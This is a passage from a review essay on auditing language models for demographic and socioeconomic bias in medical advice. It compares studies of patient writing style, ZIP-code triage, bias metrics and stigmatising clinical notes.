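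How a patient writes can affect the advice even if it reveals nothing about their demographic group. In 2025, Gourabathina and colleagues proposed testing for this with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they need to see a clinician, and whether they need a test or referral. They put these questions to five models and ten physicians in their 2026 follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*. They used GPT-4o to make patients' messages sound either more emotional and colloquial or more anxious and hesitant, and to swap or remove the patient's gender.

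On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5 per cent). When the same patients wrote in the emotional style, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16. For GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama 3.3, changes of tone reduced accuracy more than changes of gender did.

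The rewriting may sometimes have changed the medical content, since a more dramatic description of pain can suggest worse pain. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same for both versions. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but their stability is partly a result of selecting only cases where their majority verdict stayed the same.

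A model that responds to writing style can be biased if one group of patients writes in a particular style more often than another. For example, if women described their symptoms more hesitantly than men, they could get different advice even from a model that wasn't told their sex. Standard counterfactual pairs can't detect this because both versions have the same style. Detecting it requires either real messages from both groups, or pairs that differ in style along with evidence about which group uses which style.

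### How the tested models compare with current ones

Most of these results come from models that were small or old by December 2026. Yang and colleagues used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The strongest model in *Sense and Sensitivity* was GPT-4o, from 2024. Both audits by Young and Matthews mainly used open models and the large developers' smaller, cheaper models. The radiology study included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025.

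The newest model in any of these studies is Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters that Reflection AI released in October 2026. In the pain audit, Beam rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than White men's. This was one of the six differences that remained significant after the milder correction. None of the studies tested the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in December 2026.

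The older results still matter to hospitals that run open models on their own computers to protect patients' privacy, because these hospitals may keep the same model for years. The 25-point gap between two copies of Gemma 3 is a reason for each hospital to test the exact copy it uses.

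## Whether wording predicts the recommendation

Wording is easy to score, so researchers often test it and hope the result also indicates whether the advice is fair. That works only if biased wording and biased advice tend to occur together. A counterfactual pair can show either bias alone, both, or neither. The two real cases in this table come from the palliative care study by Akhras and colleagues and from Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*.

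| | Same recommendation | Different recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar wording | Invented: the model tells a man and a woman with chest tightness, "Go to an emergency department today for an ECG." | Real: Gemini 3.5 Flash sent patients from poorer postcodes to the emergency room more often, with the same kind of explanation. |
| Different wording | Invented: the model sends both to an emergency department today, but tells only the woman that worry can make tightness feel worse. | Real: GPT-4o named three drugs for a dying White patient. For a Hispanic patient it named none and advised the doctor to consider cultural factors. |

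Hanna and colleagues found no difference in wording, and the pain audit by Young and Matthews found no difference in advice, so each result covers only half of the first cell.

One case per cell shows only that each combination is possible. Whether wording predicts the recommendation depends on how many pairs fall into each cell, as with these two invented models, each tested on 1,000 pairs:

| | Same recommendation | Different recommendation | Share that differ |
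| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, similar wording | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| Model A, different wording | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| Model B, similar wording | 780 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Model B, different wording | 120 | 80 | 40% |

In both models, the wording differs in 200 pairs and the recommendation in 100, but a difference in wording helps predict a difference in recommendation only in model B. Researchers can't distinguish the models from these two rates alone, so they have to record both results for every pair.

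Researchers can also ask the question across models, by checking whether those with the largest gaps in wording have the largest gaps in advice.

### Tone and pain drugs in the same nine models

Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, measured tone and prescribing in the same models, but in separate tasks. They trained nine small models from scratch, combining three designs (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) with three collections of text. HC4 consists mainly of medical and scientific papers, while SlimPajama and FineWeb are general text, mostly from the web.

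To measure tone, the researchers gave each model the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about people such as actors and musicians, and let it write the rest. They used a sentiment classifier to label the results as positive, neutral or negative, then compared the share of each label with that for the original sentences.

To measure prescribing, Maslenkova and colleagues cut exam questions about patients in pain down to the first sentences and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They then compared the probability of each of nine opioids with and without the patient's ethnicity in the prompt. The score is the number of opioids that became significantly more likely minus the number that became significantly less likely, so it runs from −9 to 9. They call a positive score overprescription, but it means only that the drugs were more likely than for a patient of unstated ethnicity,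 not that the patient got more than they needed.

Tone predicted prescribing poorly. The three FineWeb models tended to write more positively than Wikipedia about every ethnic group, but they prescribed very differently. The GPT-2 version made eight of the nine opioids less likely for Black patients and seven less likely for White patients. The Llama version made five more likely for Black patients and six more likely for White patients.

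The HC4 models stayed closest to a neutral tone, but they tended most strongly to raise the probability of pain drugs when the prompt gave an ethnicity. The Llama version made all nine opioids more likely for American Indian or Alaska Native patients. For White patients, it made four more likely and one less likely. None of the HC4 models significantly shifted its tone for men or women, but the GPT-2 version made opioids less likely for women.

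The two measures therefore did not agree, but this is weak evidence that tone and prescribing are unrelated in general. Maslenkova and colleagues did not calculate a correlation, and the sentences they scored for tone were not about patients. They also measured how far each model's tone moved from Wikipedia's, which already differs between groups. For example, 12.6 per cent of the original sentences about Hispanic and Latino Americans were negative, the highest share of any ethnic group, and a model that reproduced this imbalance exactly would count as unchanged.

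The models are also tiny, with 124 to 179 million parameters, and were not trained to follow instructions. One of them continued a case of chest pain with "a prescription for a heart-lung transplant". Such a model's prescriptions may have little to do with a current chatbot's.

### The same explanation for rich and poor patients

Wong tested three much more capable models on a single complaint, changing only the patient's circumstances. The patient reported two weeks of constant headache with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms can mean that pressure is building up inside the skull. The models had to rate the severity from 1 to 10, choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care, and explain their reasoning.

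When the patient stated those circumstances, emergency referrals varied widely:

| Model | Lowest referral rate | Highest referral rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% (lives in a "nicer" postcode) | 73% (lives in public housing) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (has private insurance) | 100% (has no insurance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (works two jobs, no insurance) | 100% (has no insurance) |

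Each rate comes from 30 answers, which is enough to make the gaps for Gemini and Claude convincing, but GPT's gap is only 26 referrals against 30 (P = .11). GPT's lowest and highest rates are also both for uninsured patients, so its gap doesn't separate rich from poor.

Gemini and Claude gave the poorer patients more urgent advice. Wong calls this direction protective and notes that it reverses the usual pattern in hospitals, where poorer patients tend to get too little care.

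In a second test, the patient gave only a US ZIP code. Wong compared six pairs of richer and poorer neighbourhoods, such as New York's Upper East Side, with a median household income of $158,677, and the South Bronx, with $24,086. Gemini referred 75.1 per cent of patients from the poorer areas and 63.7 per cent from the richer ones. The rate was higher for the poorer area in all six pairs, and a paired test that treats each pair as one observation gives a P value of about .0002. Claude and GPT showed no consistent effect. The neighbourhoods may also differ in racial composition, so something other than income could explain Gemini's gap.

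Gemini's explanations gave no sign of this. None of its 2,100 answers to patients who gave a ZIP code mentioned income, cost, access to care or the patient's location. When patients stated their circumstances, its average severity rating stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 while its referral rate ranged from 23 to 73 per cent.

Gemini would therefore probably pass a test that measures only the wording of its explanations. Their tone, reading difficulty and topics would be much the same for both groups, because the model listed the same warning signs each time. A clinician who read one answer would find nothing wrong either, since those warning signs could support an emergency visit or a prompt appointment. Finding the bias requires counting the decisions across many answers.

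A model generates its explanation like any other text, so the explanation can omit what changed the decision. Wong's list of required fields puts the action before the reasoning. If the models answered in that order, they chose the action before explaining it.

A lexical test could still detect the gap if it covered the whole answer, because "ER" would appear more often for poorer patients. Wong looked for mentions of the patient's circumstances rather than comparing every word, so the explanations may still differ in subtler ways.

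Whether the different advice is unjustified is open to debate. An uninsured patient may be unable to get an appointment, whereas US emergency departments have to treat people regardless of their ability to pay. Wong accepts that sending such a patient to the emergency room may be right, but gives several reasons for concern:

- A ZIP code describes a neighbourhood and not the patient's own access to care.
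- The model doesn't reveal its assumption, so the patient can't correct it.
- The symptoms need urgent attention whoever has them, so the model may be undertriaging the richer patients.

The most serious finding is that Gemini sent only 58 to 72 per cent of patients from the richer areas to the emergency room, depending on the neighbourhood. However, no clinician judged which referral was correct, and the results cover only one set of symptoms.

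Telling the models to ignore the patient's job, insurance and address eliminated Claude's gap. The same instruction cut Gemini's ZIP code gap from 11.4 to 5.8 percentage points, but widened the gap for one of the six pairs of neighbourhoods.

### Simple bias scores outside medicine

Researchers in other fields have spent longer comparing simple bias scores with bias in practical tasks. An early study, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020), examined embeddings of single words rather than whole texts. The simple score measured, for example, whether words for men were closer to career words than words for women were. The practical tasks were detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to.

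The team varied the bias in the embeddings, trained a new system on each version and checked whether the bias in the system's errors changed with it. Across hundreds of trained systems, they found a moderately high correlation in a few conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most.

Part of the mismatch arose because the score and the task used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with words taken from the tasks and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still weak or no correlations for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation from earlier work disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the simple score came from a different dataset. This is a reason to measure wording and advice in the same medical answers, since the tone of HIV discharge instructions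 may be a poor guide to how a model triages chest pain.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to chatbots. One simple test gave a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and measured whether a male or female word was more likely to come next. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners.

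Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three simple tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a fair result for discharge letters may not carry over to replies to patients' messages. The study covered only seven models, all now old, and one kind of bias.

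Simple tests can also give conflicting results. According to *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard benchmarks but did show bias on a test of its word associations.

In the most recent study, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. The models first divided 100 points between more and less prestigious schools and universities that a person with each surname might have attended. They then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applicants had identical qualifications or needs but different surnames.

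Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 points higher than common ones for association with a prestigious education, yet it scored applicants with the two kinds of surname almost equally. For five of the eight models, including Gemini, an equivalence test showed that any gap in the decisions was smaller than 0.1 standard deviations. A researcher who measured only the associations would have wrongly concluded that the decisions were biased. Wong's ZIP code test shows the opposite error, in which the text looks harmless but the decision is biased.

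Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is too wide to tell whether the two are related. Hardly any model treated the applicants differently, so there was also little variation for the associations to predict. The models received explicit evidence about every applicant, which may have reduced the influence of surnames.

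### When wording changes the reader's decision

Even if wording doesn't predict the model's recommendation, it can influence whoever reads the text. The strongest evidence is a randomised experiment from 2018 with 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) at a US academic medical centre. Each read one of two notes about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who had come to the emergency department in severe pain.

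The two notes gave the same medical facts. One said that the patient "still has 10/10 pain" and was not tolerating his oxygen mask. The other said that he was "insisting" his pain was "still a 10" and that he refused the mask. The researchers took the stigmatising language from real records.

| Outcome | Neutral note | Stigmatising note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude to the patient (7 to 35, higher is warmer) | 25.1 | 20.3 |
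| Strength of pain treatment (2 to 7, residents only) | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Both differences were statistically significant (P < .001). The notes differed in about 20 places, so the effect may be larger than a typical note would have, and the experiment can't show which phrases mattered. Of those who read the stigmatising note, 55 per cent thought its author had a negative attitude to the patient.

*Artificial Intolerance* extends this experiment to language models, using the same attitude scale and, for sickle cell disease, the same four drug options. It adds cases of obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. It tests nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a neutral version of each case and on versions with between one and 21 stigmatising phrases. Vital signs and test results are the same in every version of a case.

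A single stigmatising sentence shifted the models towards less intensive treatment, and more sentences shifted them further. Changing the patient's race, gender, age or name had a much smaller effect. Himmelstein and colleagues found that clinicians use such phrases more often about Black patients, so a model that ignored race could still recommend less treatment for them. Standard counterfactual pairs would miss this, as they would with patients' writing style.

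The results also show that attitude scores can be a poor predictor of treatment. Attitude scores fell sharply in all nine models and all four conditions, but the change in treatment varied. Sickle cell disease had the largest fall in attitude and the smallest change in treatment, while fibromyalgia had the largest change in treatment. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient affected treatment most and attitude least.

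Some of the effect may come from changes in content rather than tone. In one example, a patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" becomes one who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A careful doctor might treat those two patients differently. The scoring also gives full marks to the most intensive option, such as an MRI scan and a surgical referral for knee pain, which isn't always the best care. The thousands of prompts were also all variations on four cases.

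Asking the models to reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having them first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less, which suggests that they did not identify all the phrases that influenced their answers.

### Notes by people and text by models

People wrote the stigmatising phrases in both experiments. The readers were doctors in training in one and language models in the other. The evidence that wording changes care therefore applies to human-written notes, including those that a hospital gives to a model to summarise. It doesn't yet show that differences in a model's own wording change what clinicians do.

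Models may also use fewer of the harmful phrases than clinicians do. Zhou and colleagues compared AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians signed. "Apparently" appeared at most 38 times in the drafts and 1,148 times in the signed notes, and "states", as in "the patient states", appeared 360 times in the drafts and 1,674 times in the signed notes. The terms clinicians added most often included "unreliable" and "poor historian", and the terms they removed most often included "drunk" and "unpleasant". Many of these uses may be harmless, but much of the wording that expresses doubt seems to have come from the clinicians.

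Patients read these texts too. In a study cited by Himmelstein and colleagues, about 10 per cent of patients who read their own records felt judged or offended, but clinicians had written those records as well. For model-written text, the best evidence comes from studies of plain language, such as the one by Holderried and colleagues. These studies show that a model's wording can affect what people understand, but they don't show that the smaller differences in wording between demographic groups have this effect.

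Rickman's care summaries would suit a direct test. Gemma's summaries of women were more positive in tone than its summaries of men but described their needs less fully. Researchers could randomly assign care managers either the man's or the woman's summary of the same record and ask how many hours of support they would approve.
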